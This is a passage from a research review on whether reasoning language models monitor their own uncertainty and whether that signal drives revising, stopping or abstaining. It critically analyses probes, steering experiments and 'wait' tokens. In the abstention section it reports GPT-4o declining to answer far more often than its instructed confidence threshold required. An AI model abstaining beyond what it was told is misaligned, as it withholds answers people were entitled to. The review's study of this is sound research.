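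Experiments that change the trace can better separate cause from symptom, because the researchers choose which traces to alter. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its accuracy, which suggests that the later reflection helped on balance. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that among traces for the same question, those with more reviewing were less accurate. In a further experiment, deleting the failed lines of reasoning from traces that had ended in a wrong answer raised accuracy substantially. Some rise would be likely after any fresh continuation, because all of these traces had originally ended in wrong answers. But the paper's explanation, that failed attempts bias whatever comes after them, is plausible for a system that cannot erase what it has written. If this is right, abandoning a bad approach can be the correct decision even though the text left behind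 still causes errors.

### Asking a model to try again

The same study that found spontaneous shifts unhelpful found a benefit from prompted ones. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." and ran the mathematics problems again, the smallest model's accuracy rose by 8.41 points. Their counts of repaired and spoiled answers show where the gain came from:

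| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | +6.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 21.8% | 37.1% | −4.2 points |

When Qwen2.5-1.5B revised its answers, it corrected wrong ones at almost the same rate as it replaced right ones with wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because two thirds of its first answers were wrong. This looks more like sampling another answer from the same uncertain process than detecting errors.

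Revising helped more when the first attempt had high entropy, with a gain of 15.4 points against 5.8 elsewhere. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro take this as a sign that uncertainty can guide reconsideration. The high-entropy attempts were also less often right at first, at 19.7% compared with 35.9% for the others. If the model corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the rates in the table regardless of entropy, the gains would be about 14 and 7 points. Entropy therefore helps mainly by identifying attempts that are likely to be wrong, and there is little sign that the model revises them more skilfully.

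Noticing an error and fixing it are separate abilities, so a low repair rate does not show that a model fails to notice its errors. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two separately. They gave five models 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it agreed. The models changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but their accuracy barely changed. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. Non-expert crowdworkers under the same conditions improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average.

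Tao and colleagues interpret the difference between right and wrong answers as a sign that the models detect errors, but the difference could also arise if the models simply answered again. When a model picks the right option 95% of the time on a question, a new answer rarely differs from a right first answer, but when its choices are spread over several options, a new answer often differs from a wrong first answer. The ratio would then be high even though the model had not evaluated anything.

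Tao and colleagues isolated the ability to fix errors by telling models which of their answers were wrong. The questions had four options, so a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, but Llama-3.1-405B corrected only 16.8%. A model like Llama could be excellent at detecting its errors and still correct few of them, so a low repair rate doesn't by itself show poor monitoring.

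The same difficulty appears outside mathematics. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions like the one about the bat and the ball, without copying existing ones. When a question failed, the model had to explain the failure, write advice for itself, and try again. The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because questions that had already passed stayed in the count. Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 484 had the same kind of fault as before, and the models marketed as reasoning models did no better than the others. These models could describe a mistake and then repeat it, so a correct diagnosis in a trace is weak evidence that it controls what the model does next.

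### Reversals without words

In all these studies, the model writes its revisions down, so a habit of writing revisions could contribute to the results. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, examined a model that can change its answer without writing anything in between. The model, Huginn-0125, has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its activations through the same block of four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give at that point.

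Cui and Ye gave a model 260 four-choice questions, each with the options in 25 different orders, and read its answer after each of 30 passes. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row, but a different option later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first leaned towards fish and then settled on echinoderm.

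In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, far more than chance would predict. Cui and Ye put chance at 25%, but they divide the abandoned answers among three wrong options, so a third is the fairer comparison. The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than in cases without one, though it is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase.

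Here, changing course is associated with success, unlike in the mathematics traces of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro. The comparison has the same weakness in the other direction, because the model may reverse most often on questions where a tempting wrong answer is easy to overcome. Reading the answer after every pass gives somewhat better evidence, because it shows what the model would have answered if it had stopped earlier. When a reversal ended in the correct answer, stopping while the abandoned option led would have produced a wrong one.

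A habit of writing "wait" cannot explain these reversals, but they do not require monitoring. The first passes may pick up a superficial association between "starfish" and "fish", and later passes may add knowledge about animals until "echinoderm" has more support. The answer would then change because the evidence had changed, as in a first-order model of confidence, without any process detecting that the earlier answer was unreliable.

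## Monitoring: whether models carry a signal of their own uncertainty

Koriat's students judged their memory by how much came to mind and how easily. A language model passes every token through the same layers, so a hard token takes no longer to process than an easy one, but signs of ease or difficulty other than speed could serve as cues.

### What could play the part of fluency

| Sign | What it measures | Could the model itself use it? |
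|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | How spread out the prediction is | Not the number itself, but something close to it |
| Margin between rival answers | How far the best answer leads the next best | Yes, if its activations represent both answers |
| Settling depth | How late in the layers a prediction takes its final form | Possibly, but only by comparing one layer with another |
| Agreement between steps | Whether two parts of the working fit together | Yes, because both are in the text, where any reader can compare them |
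| Agreement between attempts | Whether repeated runs reach the same answer | No, because one run has no access to the others |

The entries for entropy and settling depth depend on how a model passes information forward. The probabilities are computed from the last layer's output, and only the drawn token goes back into the model. When the model processes later tokens, each layer can attend to earlier positions, but only to the inputs that the same layer received there, so no layer has access to the last layer's earlier output. The last layer's input contains most of the same information, so the model could at best use an approximation of the entropy, while an observer can compute it exactly. The model could also, in principle, combine information from several layers at a later token and detect that a prediction had settled late.

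Entropy is also an unreliable sign of doubt about the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that reasoning models give "wait" and "but" consistently high probabilities. This may partly be a selection effect, since sampling mostly picks likely tokens. But a model about to write "wait" may well have low entropy even if it then questions its whole approach.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured settling depth by turning each layer's activations into a next-token prediction, as if that layer were the last. They counted a token as late-settling if its prediction first came close to the final one in roughly the last 15% of the layers (layer 31 or later in the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B). Words such as "and" often settle early, while results after an equals sign settle late.

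Traces with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.69 across eight model settings and four benchmarks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if late settling were the counterpart of a slow, effortful answer. Low entropy also correlated with accuracy, at 0.57. Each correlation compares only five groups of traces, which makes it higher than a correlation across single traces would be. Low entropy and early settling are both signs of ease, but low entropy went with higher accuracy and early settling with lower accuracy. This may be because settling depth partly reflects what a trace consists of, since a trace full of calculation has more late-settling tokens than one padded with connecting phrases. In one example, the answer "13" also began to settle earlier once the model had written it, so repetition may make an answer look easier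 without making it more reliable.

### Probing for correct answers

Researchers can train a probe to find whatever in the activations separates right answers from wrong ones, instead of choosing a sign of fluency in advance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with six open reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They cut each trace into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another language model find the answer in each chunk and mark it right or wrong. They then trained the probe to predict that mark from the last layer's activations at the end of the chunk. In many cases a simple weighted sum of the activations was enough.

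Two metrics measure a probe's performance. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the probability the probe assigns to answers and how often those answers are right. A useful probe needs to do well on both. If 70% of answers were right, a probe that gave every answer a 70% chance would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

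Here are the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in which Ward and colleagues steered backtracking. The last column is calculated from the probe's reported precision and recall.

| Problems | ROC-AUC | ECE | Accuracy | Always making the commoner guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.82 | 0.05 | 77% | about 71% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.84 | 0.03 | 80% | about 70% |
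| AIME 2025 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 85% | about 88% |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.67 | 0.07 | 62% | about 55% |

The accuracy on AIME is the highest of the four but the least impressive, because nearly all the model's answers there were wrong. By ROC-AUC, the probe did about as well on mathematics as Koriat's students did on ordinary questions, where the stronger feeling accompanied the recognised answer in about 85% of pairs. Larger models gave better results, although the highest score, above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, comes from only 104 answers to 25 problems.

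A probe trained on MATH worked equally well on GSM8K but reached only 0.63 on the logic puzzles. However, the signal on the puzzles was weak to begin with, and a probe trained on them still scored 0.74 to 0.81 on mathematics, so the two subjects may share part of the signal. Zhang and colleagues could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Their predictions were about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a chunk and 79% accurate at the end. Always guessing "right" would score around 70%, so the early predictions show little by this measure.

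These scores do not establish that the model monitors its own attempts, because they compare answers to different problems. Suppose half the answers come from easy problems, where 95% are right, and half from hard ones, where 30% are right. A probe that only distinguished easy problems from hard ones would reach an ROC-AUC of about 0.85. The first working condition requires the signal to separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues did not report that comparison.

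The probe also reads the last layer's activations, which determine the next token, at the end of each chunk, just before the next "wait" or "verify" or before the model stops. It could therefore have learned to recognise that the model was about to stop, which happens more often after right answers than after wrong ones. If so, the probe succeeded partly because the model's stopping behaviour already varied with correctness.

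A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long traces strengthens the signal. But the reasoning model had also written a long trace, often with several checks, before the probe read its activations, so the text contained more evidence of whether the answer was right.

### When the answer becomes readable

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used three methods to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at each point in their reasoning traces. The four-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps. The first method was a probe that predicted the answer from the model's activations so far. The second, forced answering, cut the trace off and had the model pick a letter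 immediately. The third gave only the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which either named the answer the first model was heading for or replied that it could not tell.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the text reader matched them only later. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had given option B more than 90% probability from the beginning. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

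Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose. For R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU but by only 0.012 on the harder GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions the gap was much larger than R1's. The reader was told to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which must have delayed its answers somewhat, but the forced answers show the same contrast between easy and hard questions. Which questions are easy depends on the model. For a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance even on MMLU.

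The probe, which weighed all the tokens so far, scored 88%, while one that read a single token at a time scored 32%, hardly better than chance. No single token reliably carries the answer, but the model could still use the information, since attention also combines many tokens.

Unlike Zhang's probe, this one predicts which answer the model will give. Its confidence can be high even when that answer is wrong, so it is closer to a measure of commitment than to an estimate of reliability. Commitment may also lag behind the reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which uses a different method to read commitment from the layers, describes a trace in which commitment appeared only as the model wrote that the minimum value was 16, after the step that contained the actual inference.

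### Revisions in confident traces

Boppana and colleagues then examined whether R1 and GPT-OSS revise more when they are less committed to an answer. Gemini marked each step in the MMLU traces where the model backtracked, reconsidered something or had a sudden realisation. The researchers called a trace confident if the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. The table's last two columns are calculated from the overall revision rates, 0.038 per step for R1 and 0.089 for GPT-OSS.

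| Model | Revisions per step, confident traces | Revisions per step, other traces | Share of all steps in other traces | Share of all revisions in other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 | about 72% | about 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.053 | 0.096 | about 84% | about 90% |

They conclude that revisions occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading and that they reflect genuine uncertainty, but the numbers support a weaker claim. Most revisions fall outside the confident traces, but so do most steps. If R1 had revised without regard to its confidence, 72% of its revisions would still have fallen outside them. Roughly one revision in seven came in a trace where the probe's reading stayed steady throughout.

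The definition of a confident trace also produces part of the twofold difference. When a revision changes the model's answer, the probe's confidence in the first answer falls and the trace no longer counts as confident, so the confident group could include only revisions that left the answer unchanged. The comparison also combines different questions, so a model that checked more on difficult kinds of question would show the same pattern without tracking its own progress. The difference is still evidence against the model writing "wait" at fixed intervals, which would have produced equal rates.

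Timing could provide a better test, because if doubt caused revisions, the probe's output should shift shortly before a revision. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability between consecutive steps, and looked for revisions within the next ten steps. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of windows without one, but on GPQA they were less common after a shift. In some comparisons for GPT-OSS, the revision tended to come before the shift, as if writing the revision had changed the answer. Other window sizes and thresholds gave substantially different results.

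Boppana and colleagues acknowledge finding no consistent order. Their best case for a link is a single trace about Python. R1 had reached an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 it identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed its answer, and the probe shifted at about the same time. But the revision could have come from rereading the question.

### "Wait" before and after the answer

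In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off at successive points, prompted the model for an answer, and calculated the probability of the correct number rather than of the model's eventual answer. In traces that ended correctly, this probability usually jumped suddenly instead of rising smoothly. They called each "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and each one after a "recall", since the later ones typically introduce a double-check.

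DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B, built on the same base model, was trained on only about 1,000. Before the jump, s1.1 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as R1, but R1's "wait" was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points within the next 384 tokens. After the jump, the two models used the word about equally often. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, R1 wrote it more.

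s1.1 seems to have learned that "wait" belongs in a reasoning trace without learning very well where it helps, which is close to a surface habit. R1's use of the word fits its progress better. If "wait" depended only on low confidence, however, it should become rare once the model would give the right answer, and it does not. An indiscriminate habit of checking would explain the later uses, and so would a confidence signal that responds slowly.

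The labels depend only on position, and every trace has a largest rise, so even randomly placed words would divide into rethinks and recalls. Hwang and colleagues describe these analyses as correlational. When they prevented the models from using words associated with wrong answers, such as "wait" and "alternatively", R1's average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, while s1.1's rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. The words evidently contribute to R1's accuracy, though this result doesn't show what prompts the model to write them.

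### Uncertainty from next-token training alone

A signal of uncertainty does not have to come from reinforcement learning. Wang, Alazali and Zhong, in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), trained tiny three-layer models from scratch on arithmetic in which numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. Each example had a question, one step of working and an answer, such as

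2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The researchers randomly corrupted some questions and some steps but kept the original answer, so the question and the step sometimes disagreed. The models learned only to predict the next token.

Early in training, with 1% of questions and 10% of steps corrupted, the model relied on the written step to find the answer. Later, when the question and the step disagreed, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Finally, it ignored the step and worked from the question. The uncertain middle stage was temporary because, at these rates, the question is right in about nine out of ten disagreements, so trusting it gives better predictions. When Wang and colleagues corrupted questions and steps equally often, at 10% each, the model stayed in the uncertain stage.

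As the uncertainty appeared, the model's internal states also began to differ sharply between consistent and inconsistent examples. Wang and colleagues call this implicit self-verification. The network does at least check whether steps agree, and this changes its output, but the check is crude. With equal corruption, when the question and the step imply different answers, each answer is right about 47% of the time. An ideal predictor would divide its probability between those two answers, whereas this model spread it over nearly all the possible numbers.

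The model was also responding to a mismatch in the text that any reader could find, and it could not go back and correct a step. The experiment makes it plausible that larger models acquire some sensitivity to inconsistent working before they are rewarded for correct answers, as the backtracking direction in the original Llama also suggests. Wang and colleagues did not test how reinforcement learning would affect that sensitivity.

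### Information a probe can read and information the model uses

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but "fail to exploit" this information. When they stopped the Llama model's traces on MATH as soon as the probe's score passed 0.85, token use fell by 24% and accuracy barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.2%. The model could therefore have stopped earlier, but it may still use the information. Because an outcome reward hardly discourages extra checks, a model could use its confidence to find mistakes and still carry on after a right answer.

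*Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (2024) points out that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) counts any internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones as monitoring, whether or not the model uses it. Such a signal would meet at most the first of the four working conditions.

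Some of a model's internal information about its uncertainty does not reach its own reports. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in all three subject areas it tested, probes gave better calibrated estimates than the models' stated confidence. One reason may be that models state confidence coarsely. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* cites work in which more than 78% of ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers.

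Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced a confidence signal from where it forms in the model to where the model uses it. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. Activations at the line break just after the answer accounted for 38% of the variation in these ratings, while the probabilities of the answer's tokens accounted for 10%. The ratings therefore reflected more than how fluently the model had produced the answer. But they were no better than the token probabilities at identifying correct answers, with an ROC-AUC of 0.71 against 0.75.

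To test whether the model used the information stored at the line break, the researchers copied the activations there from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one. The model's confidence rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence answers had much less effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the fall. This is good evidence, mostly from short answers without a reasoning trace, that the model uses a signal of its own confidence to produce a rating, but it doesn't show whether the model uses such a signal to revise its answers.

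A probe on the activations at the token right after the line break could also predict whether the answer was correct and how confident the rating would be, but replacing those activations had essentially no effect on the rating.

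## Control: whether that signal makes models revise or stop

Information about confidence can be present in a model without affecting what the model does. When Gemma rated its own answers, two neighbouring tokens carried such information, but only one of them affected the rating when that information was replaced. Likewise, a signal that a probe finds in a reasoning trace might not affect whether the model revises or stops.

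A correlation between a model's confidence and when it stops cannot show that confidence causes the stopping. Suppose a model always stops at its fifth answer proposal, and its confidence rises a little each time it repeats the answer. Confidence would then predict stopping very well without influencing it. To test whether confidence has an effect, a researcher would have to raise it at the second proposal without changing the text. If the model still continued to the fifth, something else must be stopping it.

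### One answer, many proposals

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) examined what three open models do just after proposing an answer, when they could either stop or go on. The models were Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen 3 32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, each with 32 billion parameters. The researchers collected about 9,400 traces on three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, 84% to 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet in those traces the models proposed it about five to nine times on average. The next word was a revision marker such as "wait" or "but" after 52% to 62% of the proposals in the middle of a trace, but after fewer than 2% of the last proposals.

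To measure confidence at each proposal, the researchers added an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They then averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. A model that gave 9 a probability of 50%, 8 a probability of 40% and 3 a probability of 10% would score 8.0. They did this on finished traces, so the added sentence could not affect whether the model had stopped.

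The ratings were only weakly correlated with stopping, at 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 among proposals in the same trace. Few proposals are the last in their trace, so even a perfect ranking would have reached only about 0.59, but 0.15 is still low. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation across proposals was 0.01. The entropy of the proposal sentence was not significantly related to whether the model then stopped.

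### Adding confidence at a proposal

If confidence does govern stopping, stated ratings evidently measure it poorly, so Cheng and colleagues looked for it in the activations. They averaged the activations at the end of the rating sentence for 100 answer proposals with high ratings and 100 with low ones, then subtracted the low average from the high one to get a confidence direction. They then added or subtracted this direction at the last token of an answer proposal, without a rating sentence, and measured how the chance of a revision marker as the next word changed.

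For comparison, they built a stopping direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. The table shows the average changes over 500 proposals, half of them final. The last two columns show how each direction changed the 0–9 rating.

| Model and direction | Marker, when subtracted | Marker, when added | Rating, when subtracted | Rating, when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, confidence | +0.36 | −0.22 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
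| Olmo 3, stopping | +0.26 | −0.30 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 3, confidence | +0.42 | −0.22 | −3.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 3, stopping | +0.40 | −0.24 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| R1-Distill, confidence | +0.40 | −0.34 | −5.2 | +0.9 |
| R1-Distill, stopping | +0.43 | −0.38 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The confidence direction changed the chance of a revision marker about as much as the stopping direction did, although the researchers had not fitted it to revising. The averages understate the fall because they include final proposals, after which a marker has almost no chance of appearing anyway. After earlier proposals, adding confidence lowered the chance by 0.37 in Olmo and Qwen and by 0.52 in R1-Distill.

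At the strength used here, the added vector was as long as a typical activation vector at that layer, so it could disturb the model in ways unrelated to confidence. Ward and colleagues found that random noise alone made "wait" somewhat more frequent. But noise can hardly explain why adding a vector makes the word rarer and subtracting the same vector makes it more frequent.

### Which comes first

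The reverse experiment failed, since subtracting the stopping direction lowered the ratings by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, compared with 3.3 to 5.2 for the confidence direction. Increases are harder to compare because many ratings were already close to 9. The two directions are also almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03.

We would expect this if confidence influences the decision to stop and the decision does not influence confidence.

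The failure may also have occurred because the stopping direction mostly promotes and suppresses particular words, which would have little effect when the next token has to be a digit. Cheng and colleagues passed each direction straight through the model's output layer to see which words it favoured. Olmo's stopping direction promoted the marker that ends the reasoning and suppressed words such as "However" and "But". The asymmetry may therefore show only that the stopping direction lies close to the model's output. The confidence direction favoured "flawless" and "perfected" when added and "questionable" and "uncertain" when subtracted, which fits the idea that it represents an evaluation. The lists for Qwen and R1-Distill were noisier.

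The researchers tested whether the ratings only reflected how likely the model was to write "wait" next by fitting another direction to proposals with a high and a low chance of a revision marker. This direction changed that chance more than any other but barely moved the ratings, so the confidence direction must contain something else. They also checked whether the confidence direction encoded position, since confident proposals tend to come later in a trace. Matching the high- and low-confidence groups by position removed 83% of the difference in position and left 89% of the effect on revision markers.

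### Effects on the rest of the trace

To test whether steering changes how long a model keeps checking its answer, and not just the probability of one word, Cheng and colleagues let the models continue from a proposal while steering every new token, more weakly than before. When the models continued from proposals in the middle of a trace, adding confidence shortened the remaining text by 1,323 tokens on average and led to about four fewer answer proposals. Subtracting confidence lengthened the text by 2,511 tokens and led to almost five more proposals. Neither intervention changed overall accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

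In one example, Olmo was given a competition problem whose answer is 107. Without steering, it proposed 107, remarked that an Olympiad problem might have a smaller answer, and started again. When steered toward higher confidence, it wrote that it would go with 107 and stopped.

Stronger interventions impaired the models. When the researchers subtracted confidence from Qwen at double the strength, its accuracy fell by 41 points and its traces became extremely long. Adding confidence made its traces longer at three times the strength that had shortened them most. Trace length alone is therefore ambiguous evidence, since an impaired model also keeps writing. The effects at moderate strengths are better evidence because accuracy held steady.

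Adding a little confidence from the first token onward shortened whole traces by 8% to 20%, but Olmo's accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. With only 30 problems, that drop could be chance, but Olmo's average loss of 2.3 points over all five test sets probably was not. When the steering began only after 5,000 tokens, Olmo scored 79.2% on the AIME, but its traces were shortened less. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes a model too sure of the steps that later ones depend on. If so, uncertainty is more useful while a model is still choosing an approach than after it has repeatedly reached the same answer.

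### Changing the words instead

A model's confidence also appears in the text it writes, which becomes part of its input. Cheng and colleagues compared the effects of the text and the internal signal, using proposals that the model had followed with a revision marker. They replaced the proposal with a confident version, added a sentence after it, or steered the model's activations at its last token without changing the words. The table shows how much each intervention changed, in percentage points, how often the model ended its reasoning within the next 128 tokens. Without intervention, it did so in about 3% to 11% of cases.

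| Change | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the proposal with a confident one | +3.0 | +6.6 | +15.2 |
| Add a neutral sentence restating the answer | +6.2 | +18.2 | +23.8 |
| Add a confident sentence | +15.9 | +27.3 | +44.2 |
| Steer toward confidence | +10.5 | +15.6 | +26.2 |

Steering cut the chance of a revision marker by 48 to 71 percentage points, far more than any change of wording did. But adding a confident sentence was more effective than steering at getting the model to stop. Evidently, the steered models often continued without writing "wait".

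The effect of the neutral sentence is the hardest result to explain in terms of confidence. The sentence only restated the answer, yet in Qwen and R1-Distill it had more than half the effect of the confident sentence. Restating an answer might raise the model's confidence, or two proposals in a row might simply be a pattern that usually comes just before the end of a trace. When the researchers instead tried to keep a model from stopping after its final proposal, steering worked better than hedged sentences. They conclude that intervening on activations is more reliable overall, which seems fair for revision markers but less so for stopping.

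### What steering leaves open

Steering shows that a state can change a behaviour when researchers impose it, but not that the state normally does so, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They also noticed that unsteered models sometimes stop out of resignation, writing that they have spent so much time on the problem that they will go with the answer they have. The models don't sound confident in those traces, so high confidence cannot be the only thing that ends a trace.

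Measurements without steering are more informative here. The researchers calculated how far the activations at each proposal pointed along the confidence direction. In Olmo and Qwen, this correlated with stopping at 0.49 and 0.64, where the highest possible value was 0.87. The stated ratings correlated with stopping at only 0.33 and 0.26 on the same proposals. So in these two models, activation along the direction that can change stopping also varies with stopping when there is no steering, though confidence and stopping could both still depend on how far the model has got.

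In R1-Distill, the direction had zero correlation with stopping, although steering had changed revision markers more than in the other two models. A strong response to steering therefore doesn't show that the direction is linked to stopping when the model isn't steered. The direction did correlate with the chance of a revision marker in all three models, so in R1-Distill it may affect the choice of the next word, while stopping depends on something else.

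Olmo and Qwen were trained with reinforcement learning, while R1-Distill learned by copying traces. That fits the suggestion that a model has to train on its own attempts before it can connect stopping with its own confidence. But this compares three models that differ in many other ways, and the researchers fitted R1-Distill's direction to a different set of problems.

Steering also adds the same amount of confidence to right and wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues examined proposals on problems where the model was known to be able to go either way, because it had reached the opposite result in another attempt or elsewhere in the same one. Combining their counts for the three models gives these rates:

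| | Confidence lowered | No steering | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals that ended in a right answer | 18% | 16% | 13% |
| Right proposals that ended in a wrong answer | 11% | 9% | 7% |

When steered toward lower confidence, the models corrected slightly more wrong answers but also spoiled slightly more right ones. Steering changed how much they revised without making them better at choosing what to revise. For confidence to serve as monitoring, a model's unsteered confidence has to be lower on its wrong attempts than on its right ones. The researchers derived the steering direction from what the models stated about their answers, and did not test whether it separates right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

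It would also help to look for causes of "wait" without assuming that they concern confidence. Cheng and colleagues cite work of this kind by Dmitrii Troitskii and colleagues (2025), who studied internal states just before "wait" and how they affect the reasoning. The method, sparse dictionary learning, breaks activations into many features, which researchers then interpret. It could find features that a confidence rating would miss, such as one for having just finished an approach. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction, which the base model already had, might be such a feature. Researchers would still need to test their labels for these features, just as they need to test the label "confidence".

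### Declining to answer

The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues is in some respects a cleaner test of control, because it measures confidence before the model can act on it. The study had four phases. Models had no option to abstain in the first phase and were given one in the second. In the third, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, and in the fourth, they told the models how confident they had to be before answering.

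In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained half the time when its earlier confidence was about 77%, and each further 10 points of confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely. In the fourth phase, the researchers varied the required confidence from 0% to 100%. Leaving out a small effect of difficulty, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

required confidence = 1.80 × its own confidence − 97.6

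with everything in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this gives about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would reach that point at a required confidence of 80%, so GPT-4o was much too cautious. Still, it combined the instruction with something that tracked its earlier confidence. Adding that confidence to a statistical model based on the instruction alone raised the share of variation it explained from 0.11 to 0.24. If abstaining is a competition between options, the instruction apparently sets how strong an answer has to be to win.

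Steering Gemma's activations by at most 6% of their size changed its abstention rate by almost 60 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues studied how the steering worked using mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible mechanisms. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstaining.

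The first figure establishes less than it seems to. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The first route measures the change in the gap between these probabilities, so finding that steering reduced abstentions by changing the gap is close to finding that it reduced them by making other options more likely.

As steering raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering did not change which answers Gemma preferred, the answers it had been withholding were right about 51% of the time, only somewhat worse than the ones it gave. This is consistent with how weakly Gemma's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers (ROC-AUC 0.62).

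This kind of abstention is only indirect evidence about revising. These models had to reply with a single token, and the prompt gave them the option to decline. A reasoning model that writes "wait" has to interrupt itself without being offered that option, and its uncertainty may concern one step out of hundreds. It can also reread its own reasoning, so it could find a mistake without a separate confidence signal.

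Low confidence can be a reason to abstain without being a reason to revise. A model that is 40% sure of a fact should abstain if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. It should revise only if another attempt is likely to help, and a model that never learned the fact gains nothing by thinking again. A model could therefore use its confidence well when deciding whether to abstain but hardly use it when deciding whether to revise. Kumaran and colleagues treat the use of confidence in longer reasoning as an open question.

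### Forcing and forbidding "wait"

Other experiments test how the word "wait" affects the reasoning that follows it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, a program prevented it and added "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

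This program reproduces only the surface habit, since it writes "Wait" whenever the model tries to finish, whatever the model's state. Repeating it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off after about six repetitions, and too many could send the model into loops. Indiscriminate checking can thus help somewhat, as expected from the arithmetic of outcome rewards, so a benefit from "Wait" is not evidence that a model writes it for a good reason.

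The researchers also tried other words, blocking the ending twice each time:

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending not blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
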